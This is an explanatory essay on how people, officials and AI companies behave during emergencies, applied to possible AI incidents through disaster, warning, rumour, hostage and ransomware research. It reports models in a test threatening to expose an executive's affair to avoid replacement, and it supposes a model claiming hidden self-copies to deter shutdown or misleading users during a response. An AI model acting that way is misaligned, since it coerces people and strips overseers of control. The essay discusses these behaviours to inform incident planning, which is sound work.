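Warnings of computer failure do not always cause bank runs. Before 1 January 2000, many people feared that software would misread the date, and Alan Greenspan of the US Federal Reserve worried that the public would empty its bank accounts. The Federal Reserve stored extra cash, the computers mostly worked, and no run took place. Deposit insurance also gives ordinary customers little reason to rush to withdraw their money, if they trust the insurance and can do without the money for a few days.

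An AI-driven outage is more likely to cause runs and stockpiling than panic in Quarantelli's sense. Panic requires a sudden threat to life in a small space, whereas a run requires only that something is scarce, that it goes to whoever comes first, and that people believe others are already acting. An outage that stopped fuel deliveries or card payments would create all three conditions for a run. People would probably start by withdrawing cash and buying fuel, water and batteries, because most have no insurance against supplies running out.

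### What to expect of the public

When an AI incident causes visible harm, such as a blackout or a train that stops in a tunnel, most people will probably stay orderly and help those near them, including strangers. A minority will push or run, especially in a crowded place where exits seem to be closing, and false alarms could injure people. Several decades of field studies of many kinds of disaster provide strong evidence for the general prediction. The evidence is only moderate when people have a few minutes to escape, because the shipwreck studies conflict and the Tower of London case is evidence against it. If the outage lasts beyond a few hours or threatens supplies, people will also stockpile. The evidence for that is moderate to strong, since people did so in Spain and Portugal within a day and after a cyberattack on a pipeline. Widespread looting is unlikely, though more likely in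 a city already under severe strain.

When the harm is invisible, as with a model that may have copied itself or read private data, most people will probably do nothing at first. If a credible source then confirms the danger without making clear who is safe, far more people will take precautions than were advised to, especially if the precautions are easy, and many unaffected people will ask for help or reassurance. The evidence for this is moderate for radiation, where it rests on a few well-studied accidents, and weak for AI. Nobody knows what precaution most people would take in an AI incident in place of driving to a relative's house. There is moderate evidence that distrust of the company would outlast the incident, especially if its first assurances proved false.

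## How warnings and rumours reach the public

How people react to an AI incident will depend a good deal on what they hear, how soon and from whom. Hardly anyone outside a lab can watch a model misbehave, so most will learn of it from a message or from noticing that others are worried.

### From a message to an action

*The Protective Action Decision Model* (Lindell and Perry, 2012) describes how people get from a warning to a response as a series of questions they ask themselves. It draws on research into floods, hurricanes, volcanic eruptions, and chemical and nuclear accidents. For example, suppose a bank texts its customers that one of its AI agents has been making payments nobody approved.

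People first learn of a threat from what they see, hear or smell, what they notice others doing, and what somebody tells them. A tornado provides all of these cues. People cannot sense radiation or a fault in a bank's payment agent, so the bank's customers depend almost entirely on its message. A warning can fail because people do not receive it, attend to it or understand it. English-language radio carried a tornado warning for Saragosa, Texas, but missed residents who listened to Spanish-language stations. Technical words such as "millirem" also confuse people, and "compromised credentials" probably would too.

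Next, the customer decides whether the threat is real. They may doubt it because of normalcy bias, and also because a text about strange payments looks just like a scam. A customer who believes the message then asks whether the danger is personal, which depends on whether the agent can reach their account and whether they could lose enough to make acting worthwhile.

If so, the customer considers what they could do, which option is best and whether to act at once. They might freeze a card, move their money or wait. Official advice on what to do is often incomplete. Lindell and Perry give the example of officials telling people to boil their drinking water without saying whether they also need boiled water for making ice, brushing their teeth or washing dishes. People also put off burdensome precautions while they think they have time. Many hurricane evacuees leave at the last minute without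 allowing for traffic.

Whenever the customer cannot answer one of these questions, they stop to look for information. They work out what they need to know, where to find it and whether they need it now, and then go back to the question. If the bank's phone lines are busy, they will ask friends or search online. This searching is the milling that delayed people in the World Trade Center. It usually ends in a decision, but an ambiguous warning can keep people checking until it is too late to act.

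Lindell and Perry acknowledge that few people go through every step in this order, and a source with enough authority can get people to leave without explaining why. This flexibility makes the model hard to disprove. They also say it is not entirely clear what motivates people to protect themselves, and in some studies perceived risk was unrelated to whether people prepared. The model is therefore more useful as a list of questions a warning has to answer than for predicting who will act.

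### What a good warning contains

Mileti and Sorensen (1990), in *Communication of emergency public warnings*, reviewed more than 200 studies and concluded that how a warning is worded and delivered greatly influences how people respond. A complete warning gives its source, the hazard, the place, the time and what to do. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* still recommends the same five parts. They fit an AI incident fairly well, except that "place" usually has to mean products and accounts.

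| Part | Flood warning | AI incident notice |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The county emergency office | The company, ideally with confirmation from an outside body |
| Hazard | Fast water, deep enough to carry off cars | What the system is doing and what harm it causes |
| Place | All streets below the railway | The products, versions and accounts at risk |
| Time | Water arrives at about 6 p.m. | When it began, how soon to act and when to expect news |
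| What to do | Walk to the school on the hill | The exact setting to change or service to disconnect |

A vague notice, invented here but of a familiar kind, might read:

> We are aware of an issue affecting some users of our AI tools. Our teams are investigating, and we will share more when we can. The safety of our users is our top priority.

A customer who reads this cannot answer any of Lindell and Perry's questions. A complete notice, from an equally fictional company, could read:

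> Larch AI security team, Tuesday 9 March, 2:20 p.m. London time. Since about 11 a.m. today, our coding assistant, Larch Code, has been deleting files from customers' online storage. This can happen to any account, in any country, that lets Larch Code edit its storage. If yours does, disconnect it now, even if your files look normal. Open Settings, choose Storage and press Disconnect. Do not ask Larch Code to restore lost files. If you use only the Larch chat app, you do not need to do anything, because the app cannot reach your storage. We do not yet know whether we can recover the files. We will post our next update on our status page at 3 p.m.

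The sentence about the chat app should reduce the evacuation shadow, since unaffected customers can learn from it why they are safe. The admission about lost files deals with a conflict in the standard advice that warnings should be both certain and accurate. Early in an incident a company cannot be certain about everything, but it can say what it knows, what it doesn't, and when it will give the next update. Including detail does carry a risk, because an attacker or a system working against the response can read the notice too.

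Even professionals seldom write complete warnings. *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Olson, Sutton and colleagues, 2023) found that only 8.5 percent of the US phone alerts it examined had all five parts of a warning. The source and the time were missing most often. According to FEMA, the US federal disaster agency, the sample was 6,080 alerts sent between 2012 and April 2022. It excluded National Weather Service alerts, which may be more complete. More than two thirds of the messages were limited to 90 characters, which partly excuses the omissions, but an AI company writing to its customers would not have that limit.

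It is less clear which part of a warning matters most. Jeannette Sutton, one of the researchers on that study, ran an experiment with warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release, leaving out a different part each time. The effect depended on which part was missing and on the hazard, so we can't infer from this work which omission would do most harm in a notice about an AI system.

### The Hawaii missile alert

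At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a warning that a ballistic missile was on its way. It told people to take shelter at once and ended "THIS IS NOT A DRILL." Television and radio stations carried it too. There was no missile; the state's emergency management agency had been running a drill during a change of shift.

McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, testimony to the US Senate for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), explains how Hawaii's emergency management agency sent the alert during a drill. The recording that opened the drill contained the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill", and the employee at the console believed the attack was real. Nobody was supervising the drill because the supervisors had misunderstood each other about which shift would run it. The agency did not require a second person to approve a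 live alert.

The agency realised its mistake almost at once but took far longer to tell the public. MPR News (2018) reported that the agency informed Governor David Ige at 8:09. It posted a denial on Twitter and Facebook at 8:20, and Ige passed this on at 8:24, later explaining that he had not known his Twitter password. The correction did not reach phones and televisions until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert. The agency's checklist had no procedure for an all-clear. Gissing and Avci (2018), in *The Hawaii nuclear alert*, add that local officials thought they needed federal approval to cancel the alert. Meanwhile, many people who called 911 could not get through, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

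Researchers disagree about what people did in those 38 minutes. DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed residents for *Death was not in the agenda for the day*. *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the survey, reports that most residents looked for more information instead of seeking shelter immediately. Gissing and Avci collected media interviews with 207 people and concluded that most (136) had taken protective action.

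Much of this disagreement arises because Gissing and Avci counted phoning or texting other people, packing, and gathering the family as protective action. Only 43 people said they had tried to shelter in the building they were in, 15 said they had tried to leave for shelter elsewhere, and 12 said they had left an open space to find shelter, which makes at most 70 people, or about a third of the sample. Neither sample was random. DeYoung and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and email, which probably favoured people who look for information online, while journalists tend to interview people with a dramatic story.

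Both studies found that people did not know what to do. In Gissing and Avci's sample, 18 people said so, and seven of the 16 who took no action thought nothing would help. The message told people to seek shelter but did not specify what kind or name a source. It used 88 of the 90 characters that phone alerts then allowed.

Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before Hawaii's false missile alert was corrected with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after. Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards they blamed the agency that sent the alert, complained that they had not known how to take shelter, and asked how they could trust the next one. The researchers found the tweets by searching for words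 such as "missile" and "alert", so some probably came from people nowhere near Hawaii.

McGinnis told the Senate that the alert had caused "widespread panic", but the Disaster Research Center sent a team to Hawaii and one of its researchers, Jennifer Trivedi, was surprised at how calm people had been. She found that almost nobody used the word "panic", according to the University of Delaware. In the media interviews, 21 of the 207 people did describe themselves as panicked. Many people were terrified, and some ran, but the message had told them to get indoors.

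University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert* describes an analysis of more than a million tweets, led by Nickolas Jones, which found that signs of anxiety persisted for days after the alert. The false alarm seems to have damaged trust in missile warnings more than trust in other warnings. DeYoung's respondents said they would be more likely to believe a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. A false alarm about a runaway AI system might likewise damage trust in later AI warnings more than in warnings generally, though survey answers are only a rough guide to what people would do.

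### Rumour as a way to fill a gap

The agency told the public nothing more for 13 minutes after the Hawaii alert, and rumours form in such gaps. The sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani argued in *Improvised News* (1966) that people produce rumours when they want more news than official channels supply. They pool what they have seen and heard, propose explanations and drop those that do not fit. A rumour in this sense can be true, and passing it on is a kind of milling.

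The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had earlier put a similar idea into a formula, in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947):

amount of rumour ≈ importance × ambiguity

Because the formula multiplies importance by ambiguity, there should be no rumour if either is zero. Suppose the failure of a payment system scores 8 out of 10 for importance and 6 for ambiguity, which gives 48. A company cannot make people care less about their money, but a clear notice that cut the ambiguity to 2 would reduce the result to 16.

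Allport and Postman's formula, which multiplies importance by ambiguity, is famous but has little evidence behind it. In their best-known experiments, one person described a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on down a chain. These experiments show how a story loses detail, but they do not test whether importance and ambiguity multiply, and there are no agreed units for either. The psychologist Ralph Rosnow, reviewing later research, found better support for uncertainty and anxiety than for importance. The safest reading is that unexplained events that matter to people produce more rumours.

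Studies of social media support that weaker claim. Onook Oh, Manish Agrawal and H. Raghav Rao (2013) analysed tweets from three crises, including the 2008 terrorist attacks in Mumbai. The lack of a clear source contributed most to rumour, followed by personal involvement and then anxiety. Jones and colleagues studied about 3,400 students who had been through a campus lockdown. Rumours arose and spread during a 90-minute gap in official updates, and students who relied on social media for critical news reported more acute stress. The study cannot show which came first, since frightened students may have searched harder for news.

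Corrections often fail to catch up with rumours. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, a false story spread on Twitter that an eight-year-old girl had died while running the race. Kate Starbird and colleagues (2014) found that tweets repeating the story outnumbered tweets correcting it by more than 40 to one. In later work, Starbird treats online rumours as collective sense-making, much as Shibutani did, but she emphasises that some participants exploit the process for attention, money or political advantage.

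An AI incident would be highly ambiguous, because outsiders cannot inspect the system and the company may not understand it either. People could also wait much longer for information than they did after the Hawaii alert. In July 2026, five days passed between the two public disclosures of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

### Disaster rumours and AI-written alerts in 2026

Filling the gap promptly does not always stop the rumours. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) reports that rumours now spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up, which slows relief. It opens with the 2023 Maui fires, which killed more than 100 people. The fires began when a broken power pole sparked against dry vegetation, but thousands of people shared claims that the government had started them with an energy weapon. US officials saw accounts linked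 to China spreading a similar story about a "weather weapon". Other accounts claimed that the federal disaster agency would seize the homes of people who applied for aid.

Shibutani's theory does not explain these rumours very well, because an ordinary explanation was available. The people who believed the rumours distrusted whoever supplied that explanation. The rumour about homes could also discourage people from applying for help. After an AI incident, a company might announce that it had deleted every copy of a model, and many people might decide that the company was lying or that the model had fooled it. Outsiders would have no easy way to check. More detail from the company would do little to reassure people who already distrust it, though an independent body might persuade some of them.

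AI systems also now help to write warnings. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a county emergency manager in Alabama who asked a chatbot for a graphic showing where Hurricane Isaias might bring a jet of high winds, then published the graphic, which was wrong. Most emergency agencies do not allow staff to use generative AI, according to Bittle, but experts think many do so anyway. Chatbots could help, since emergency managers tend to write in jargon and leave out things they assume the public knows. A chatbot could easily check a draft for the five parts of a warning, but it cannot make up for a writer who does not know whether the content is true.

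Evidence on whether people trust AI-written messages comes mostly from outside emergencies. Elise Karinshak and colleagues (2023) compared vaccination messages from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with those from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Participants found GPT-3's messages more persuasive but preferred messages without an AI label. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people rated news headlines labelled as AI-generated as slightly less accurate, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. An AI-written alert might be clearer but less believable once people knew AI had written it. The label would probably do more harm during an AI incident, because people would have just stopped trusting AI.

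### When the chatbot is what failed

In Lindell and Perry's model, people who are unsure of a warning look for a second source, usually through a different channel. Many people now ask a chatbot about such warnings, but in an AI incident the chatbot may be the system that has failed.

In the simplest case, a chatbot stops working and people lose a source of information when they want one. A working chatbot may be more dangerous if it has no current information and answers anyway. After a large earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrongly told some users that officials had cancelled Hawaii's tsunami warning. Chatbots are no more reliable about themselves. When the social network X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, Grok gave users several conflicting explanations. Musk replied that the suspension was an error and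 that Grok did not know why it had happened.

The worst case is an AI system that is working against the emergency response, or that an attacker controls. It could tell people that the warning was a hoax, or give each person a different answer. Somebody would soon notice a false statement on a public website and object, but people can't see each other's private conversations, so those who usually correct rumours would see few of the false statements.

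Checking with a second AI assistant may not help either, because many apps run on a few companies' models. A customer who asks three of them may be asking the same model three times. If each answer had an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong less than 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If all three came from the same faulty model, the figure could be as high as 20 percent.

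After the Hawaii alert, the FCC advised officials to correct a false alert over the same systems that had carried it. That advice is hard to apply when the system carrying the message is an AI assistant that is itself the problem. A company could have a person write a fixed notice, display it above every conversation outside the model's control, and send the same text by email and through the news media. Nobody seems to have studied how people behave when the assistant they consult is the source of the danger. But participants in the robot guide experiment followed the robot after watching it lose its way, so users may keep consulting the assistant.

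### Officials and executives who expect panic

People in charge sometimes withhold a warning because they fear how the public will react. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologist Lee Clarke and the risk communication researcher Caron Chess wrote that powerful people may fear that the public will panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. The term "elite panic" now usually means harmful overreaction by officials or executives, often because they expect the public to panic.

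New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina is a frequent example. The mayor and the police chief repeated stories of murder and rape among people sheltering in the Superdome stadium. Most of these stories proved false or exaggerated. Two days after the storm, while people were still stranded, the mayor ordered most of the police to leave rescue work and deal with looting. The officials acted on rumours much as anyone might, but their authority over the police meant that fewer officers were left to rescue people.

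Clarke and Chess called their argument about elite panic evocative, not conclusive. Observers usually identify elite panic afterwards, when they know that a decision turned out badly. Critics raise the same objection to describing crowds as panicked. Quarantelli defines panic as losing self-control and fleeing, so a mayor who moves police from rescue to patrol has not panicked by his definition. Researchers who use a narrow definition for the public and a loose one for officials cannot fairly compare the two groups. "Overreaction" would be a more accurate word, but the mechanism is plausible.

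There is evidence that people in charge during emergencies believe myths about how the public behaves. Jarrett (2013), in *Police and safety professionals fall for myths about people’s behaviour in emergencies*, summarises the professionals' answers in John Drury's survey of 448 people in Britain. The 115 police officers tended to agree that crowds exaggerate threats, that emotion overcomes reason and that fear is contagious, but thought the emergency services were immune to all this. The 46 civilian emergency planners and 120 football stewards held similar views and were more inclined to believe that people use disasters as a cover for disorder.

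The professionals surveyed expected panic, but they rejected several other myths. They did not think that survivors become helpless, and they recognised that crowds often cooperate. They also recognised that people often underestimate danger, which contradicts their view that crowds exaggerate it. Many favoured strict top-down control by experts, but they opposed restricting information in an emergency, which belief in panic is supposed to encourage. Some of the measures relied on a single question, and nobody knows how closely the answers match decisions in a real emergency. The survey supports the claim that professionals expect panic, but it is some evidence against the claim that this expectation leads them to withhold information.

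### What AI companies rehearse

In October 2026, the news site Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophic AI event (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could influence any laws that followed.

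An OpenAI spokesperson gave a milder account of the company's exercises, saying that teams work through a range of scenarios to prepare for a variety of circumstances and that the company does not treat those scenarios as inevitable. The spokesperson did not say whether any of them involved a public revolt. Anthropic declined to comment.

In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026) sees the exercises as a repeat of 30 years of warnings about cyberattacks. In his view, the script is that catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless the scenario is frightening enough to make it act sooner. In 1996, for example, the research organisation RAND published a study with "The Day After" in its title that described a scenario in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson notes that cyberattacks have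 been the least effective of Iran's responses in the present war. He accepts that planning for emergencies is worthwhile but thinks that such exercises also serve as marketing to Congress.

The part about marketing fits what Axios reported, since a company that was mainly worried about a blackout would not put most of its effort into briefing legislators. The part about panic fits less well, because the executives in Curi's report expect people to be angry with AI companies and their leaders, not to panic. Disaster research gives some support to the expectation of anger, since technological accidents have often left lasting distrust. The planning is not elite panic either, because nobody has overreacted yet. The past failures of cyber predictions are also a limited guide to systems that can now carry out much of an attack themselves.

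The reported emphasis is still concerning. Executives who see the public mainly as a future opponent may be tempted to delay a warning, or to let lawyers remove its useful details, when people would need prompt, specific information. Axios relied largely on unnamed sources, and the companies may well rehearse public warnings in other exercises it did not hear about.

### What to expect of warnings and rumours

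When an AI company or a government issues a warning, most people will check it before they act, and they will check for longer if it is vague. The evidence for this is strong. *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (National Academies, 2018) reports that this checking, known as milling, occurs whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. It occurred even during Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert, when people thought they had only minutes to live. The first notice will probably leave out something people need, most likely who exactly is at risk or what they should do. The evidence for this is moderate, because the best data come from public agencies, not companies.

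Rumours will start during any long official silence, and corrections will reach fewer people than the rumours did. There is moderate to strong evidence that silence encourages rumour, but none of it can be used to calculate how much. Some people will still believe the rumours after a full explanation, especially if it comes only from the company responsible.

Some users will ask the failing system what is going on, and some will believe its answer. This prediction is inferred from general studies of trust in machines and a few chatbot errors, so the evidence for it is weak. The evidence that executives will withhold or delay warnings because they expect panic is also weak. They may still delay because they are unsure of the facts, afraid of being sued or, as happened in Hawaii, waiting for permission they do not need.

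## What hostage situations show about dependence and bargaining

Most AI incidents will involve no bargaining. If a coding assistant deletes files by mistake, for example, staff can try to stop it without negotiating. Research on hostages is useful when an attacker or an AI system threatens harm unless responders give something up, or when people depend so heavily on a failing system that they resist turning it off.

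In tests, AI systems have made threats without being told to. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave models access to a fictional company's email, which showed that an executive who planned to replace them was having an affair. In one version, two of the models threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure does not measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

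### The Stockholm bank siege

On 23 August 1973 Jan-Erik Olsson, a convict on the run from prison, walked into a bank in central Stockholm with a submachine gun. He took four employees hostage and demanded three million kronor and the release of Clark Olofsson, a well-known bank robber. The government brought Olofsson to the bank to calm things down, and the two men and their hostages ended up in the vault. After 131 hours the police used tear gas, although Olsson had threatened to kill the hostages if they used it. Both men surrendered, and none of the hostages suffered permanent injuries.

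During the siege, one hostage, Kristin Enmark, telephoned the prime minister, Olof Palme, and, according to The Manila Times (2023), told him that she trusted the two men completely, adding, "I'm afraid of the police." Another, Sven Säfström, later said that when Olsson treated them well, "we could think of him as an emergency God" (Smithsonian Magazine, *The Six-Day Hostage Standoff That Gave Rise to 'Stockholm Syndrome'*). Christopher Klein recounts that the day after the siege ended, Elisabeth Oldgren asked a psychiatrist why she did not hate the robbers.

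Nils Bejerot, a psychiatrist who advised the police during the siege, coined the term that became "Stockholm syndrome". The FBI agent Thomas Strentz defined it in his 1979 article *Law Enforcement Policy and Ego Defenses of the Hostage* as captives' positive feelings towards their captor combined with negative feelings towards the police. The captor often comes to like the captives too. Strentz thought the bond was automatic and probably unconscious, and compared a hostage to an infant who loves whoever feeds and protects it.

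Enmark has rejected this account. Min (2023), in *Stockholm Syndrome 50 years on*, quotes her as saying that she was not in love but had "survived six terrifying days in a bank vault". She later had an affair with Olofsson, but described him in her memoir as her chance of survival during the siege. She also wrote that she had been caught between a death threat from the robber and another from the police.

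Enmark's fear of the police was reasonable. Strentz notes that most hostages who die or are injured are harmed during a police assault, and nine Israeli hostages had died in a failed rescue at the Munich Olympics a year earlier. Cecilia Åse, a professor of gender studies, told Min that the syndrome was a constructed concept, used to explain hostages' behaviour when the state has failed to protect them. Åse's view is a persuasive explanation of Enmark's call to Palme, but it explains less well why some hostages still felt indebted to the robbers weeks after the danger had passed, while also having nightmares about the robbers escaping.

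### How often hostages side with their captors

In 1999, the FBI psychologist Dwayne Fuselier used the bureau's national database of hostage and barricade incidents, which then covered more than 1,200 incidents. Reportedly, 92 percent of the victims had shown no sign of Stockholm syndrome. The figure rises to 95 percent if we also count as unaffected the victims whose only symptom was anger at the police, usually over slow negotiations. These figures depend on what police officers noticed and reported, and they may understate how common the syndrome is in long sieges, which give captives and captors more time to get to know each other.

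Psychiatrists have not agreed on what counts as a case of Stockholm syndrome. Namnyak and colleagues searched four research databases for their 2008 review and found only 12 papers that met their inclusion criteria, most of them case reports. Nobody had validated any diagnostic criteria, and no international classification of diseases listed the syndrome. The five famous cases they compared shared four features, but journalists may have reported those cases because they were so striking.

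Strentz describes a more informative comparison. In September 1976 Croatian hijackers took over a flight from New York with 95 people on board. They released some passengers after about three hours and held most of the others for about 25 hours. Interviewers later spoke to all but two of the hostages. They expected those held longer to be more sympathetic to the hijackers, but the length of captivity made no clear difference. Passengers who had discussed the hijackers' cause with them often felt great sympathy, and some started a defence fund for them, although a bomb the hijackers had left in New York had killed a police officer. Passengers who had suffered abuse, or had slept through much of the flight, wanted the maximum penalty.

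If friendly contact matters more than captivity, people could become attached to an AI system even if it never threatens them. Many users talk to a chatbot every day, and it is nearly always pleasant to them. Staff who have worked with a model for months may also find it hard to believe it is dangerous. These predictions extrapolate from one hijacking, though, and its passengers were talking to human beings.

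### Flight 93

Captives may also cooperate because they think it is their best chance of survival, and new information can change their minds. Four hijackers attacked the crew of United Airlines Flight 93 at 9:28 a.m. on 11 September 2001. They told the passengers to stay seated and said there was a bomb on board. Airlines had trained crews to cooperate with hijackers because earlier hijackings had usually ended in negotiations on the ground.

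The 9/11 Commission found that at least ten passengers and two crew members on United Airlines Flight 93 phoned people on the ground. In at least five of the calls, people discussed the attacks on the World Trade Center. One caller said the passengers were voting on whether to rush the hijackers, and they began their assault at 9:57. Six minutes later the hijackers crashed the plane in a Pennsylvania field, killing everyone on board, about 20 minutes' flying time short of their target in Washington.

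Sitting still is sensible if hijackers want to bargain but fatal if they plan to crash the plane. The passengers on Flight 93 concluded from the calls that their hijackers probably planned a crash. Time may have mattered as well as information. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 175, which hit the south tower, had also talked about storming the cockpit, but they had only about 20 minutes between the hijacking and the crash, compared with 35 on Flight 93. Later events still fit the explanation that passengers acted on what they had learned. In December 2001, passengers and crew overpowered a man who was trying to light a bomb in his shoe, without waiting to hear what he wanted.

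During an AI incident, responders may know little about a threat except what the system or attacker tells them. Suppose a model claims to have hidden copies of itself that will release private data if anyone shuts it down. Staff who cannot check this may hesitate, but they can go ahead if another company tells them the copies do not exist. That information has to come through a channel the model can't read or alter, as the passengers' calls did.

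### How police negotiate

*Voices off*, a history of one of psychologist Stanley Milgram's later projects, traces the first police hostage negotiation team to New York in 1972, after the Munich killings. Harvey Schlossberg, a detective and clinical psychologist, developed nonviolent ways for the team to deal with hostage-takers.

Police first contain the scene so the captor cannot leave, take more hostages or bring in help. A negotiator then slows things down by keeping the captor talking, asking about small needs such as food, and avoiding both flat refusals and quick concessions. Meanwhile, other officers find out who is inside and prepare a rescue in case the talks fail.

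In a hostage situation, someone other than the negotiator commands the operation. When the captor demands a car, the negotiator can honestly reply that the commander has to decide, which gains time and lets the captor blame the absent commander for a refusal. The arrangement also protects the commander's judgement, because the negotiator has to build a relationship with the captor and may start to see things the captor's way. At a lab, whoever exchanges messages with an attacker or a model should likewise have no power to grant the other side's demands.

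Separating the roles of negotiator and commander works only if the two sides coordinate. During the 1993 siege of a religious group's compound near Waco, Texas, negotiators persuaded 35 people to come out. But commanders cut off the electricity just after two people had left, which made cooperation look pointless to those still inside. After 51 days, the siege ended in a fire, and 76 people died.

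Negotiators also encourage captors and hostages to get to know each other, since it is harder to kill someone you have come to like. *Understanding Stockholm Syndrome* (De Fabrique, Romano and colleagues, 2007) suggests ways to use this bond to improve hostages' chances of survival. *Confronting the Terrorist Hostage Taker* (Fuselier and Noesner) says that police should handle terrorists much as they handle criminals, so the method seems to work for people with different motives. But it has always relied on the captor being human, and nobody knows whether rapport would restrain an AI system.

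### When delay helps the other side

A human captor gets tired and hungry, and their initial fear or anger usually fades. The police can work in shifts, so each hour tends to improve their position. An AI system does not need sleep, and an attacker who uses one can leave it working overnight. It might use a long conversation to copy itself, steal more data or find out which threats alarm the staff most.

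Delay helps the side that makes better use of the time. Suppose a network has 200 servers, and responders can secure 10 an hour while an intruder takes over 30. After five hours of talks, the responders will have 50 servers and the intruder 150. If the responders first cut the connections between servers, the intruder can't take any more, and the same five hours help the responders. Talking is therefore useful only once the intruder is contained, or if it keeps the intruder from acting.

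Even human attackers are now fast. The security firm CrowdStrike reported that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to another. Harm may therefore occur before a lab has chosen a negotiator.

### Ransomware

Ransomware is the closest modern equivalent to a hostage situation at an AI company. Criminals encrypt an organisation's files, steal copies of them or both, and demand money. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organisations and to work out how much to demand from each.

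A firm that cannot open its files usually starts by asking how long it would take to recover without the attackers' help. It then considers what each day of downtime costs, whether the attackers' decryption tool is likely to work, and whether payment would be legal, since some gangs are under sanctions. Leaving aside stolen data and the law, a simple estimate is:

largest ransom worth paying = chance that the tool works × days saved × cost per day

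Suppose downtime costs a firm $500,000 a day. Restoring the files from backups would take ten days. The attackers' tool would take four, but has only a 70 percent chance of working. Paying is worthwhile up to 0.7 × 6 × $500,000, or $2.1 million. If better backups cut recovery to six days, the limit drops to $700,000. The firm is likely to gain more from good backups than from skilful haggling. The estimate also excludes the harm to others, because each payment funds further attacks.

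Fewer firms now pay ransomware gangs. Coveware, a company that negotiates with the gangs, reported that the share of its clients that paid fell from 85 percent in early 2019 to 23 percent in the third quarter of 2025. In a 2025 survey by the security firm Sophos, about half of organisations paid after attackers encrypted their data. The median payment was $1 million, and just over half of those that paid had bargained the price down. Coveware's figure is lower partly because it includes cases in which criminals stole data without encrypting it, and partly because its clients had hired expert help.

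After a ransomware attack in 2021, Colonial Pipeline's chief executive authorised a payment of about $4.4 million before the company knew how badly its systems were damaged. The decryption tool it received was so slow that the company also had to use its own backups. In 2024 the owner of Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims across the United States, paid a ransomware gang $22 million. The gang's leaders apparently kept all the money, and the partner who had carried out the attack still had the data. A second gang then demanded another payment. A deal with an AI system could fail in the same way if other copies of the system do not keep to what one copy agreed.

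The comparison is weakest on what the other side wants. Gangs want money and need a reputation for keeping their word, or nobody would pay them. An AI system might instead demand more computing power, a password or a promise that it can keep running. A firm that has paid a ransom can at least rebuild its network, but any of these concessions could help the AI system make a stronger threat later.

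### Users who opposed the withdrawal of GPT-4o

People can also resist a shutdown when nobody has threatened them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users had found GPT-4o unusually warm, and after protests OpenAI restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI retired the model again on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and this time did not reverse the decision.

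The protesters were a small share of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by then, so the true number may have been several times higher. A petition to bring the model back had 21,900 signatures in February, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026).

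For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages. About 23,000 of the posts gave one or two reasons for keeping GPT-4o. Of these, 37 percent mentioned trust, emotional support or an ongoing relationship, 31 percent mentioned the way the model responded, 29 percent mentioned users' rights, and 28 percent said nothing else was an adequate replacement. Wu used one of OpenAI's own models to classify the posts and has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200.

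Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model and 13 percent dependence on it for work or other tasks. One user had given the chatbot a name and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About half of the posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed" used the language of rights, compared with 15 percent of other posts. Only 31 posts described the change that way, so the result only weakly suggests that compulsion itself provokes resistance.

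Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users went beyond complaining and were building their own versions of GPT-4o, using OpenAI's programming interface to train them on the original. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that eight months after the retirement, supporters were asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware could run GPT-4o, and no company could then shut it down everywhere.

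*Empathy Is Not What Changed (2026)* mentions one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The model does not have to intend this, since people defend things they are fond of. Their opposition would matter a great deal if the model were dangerous.

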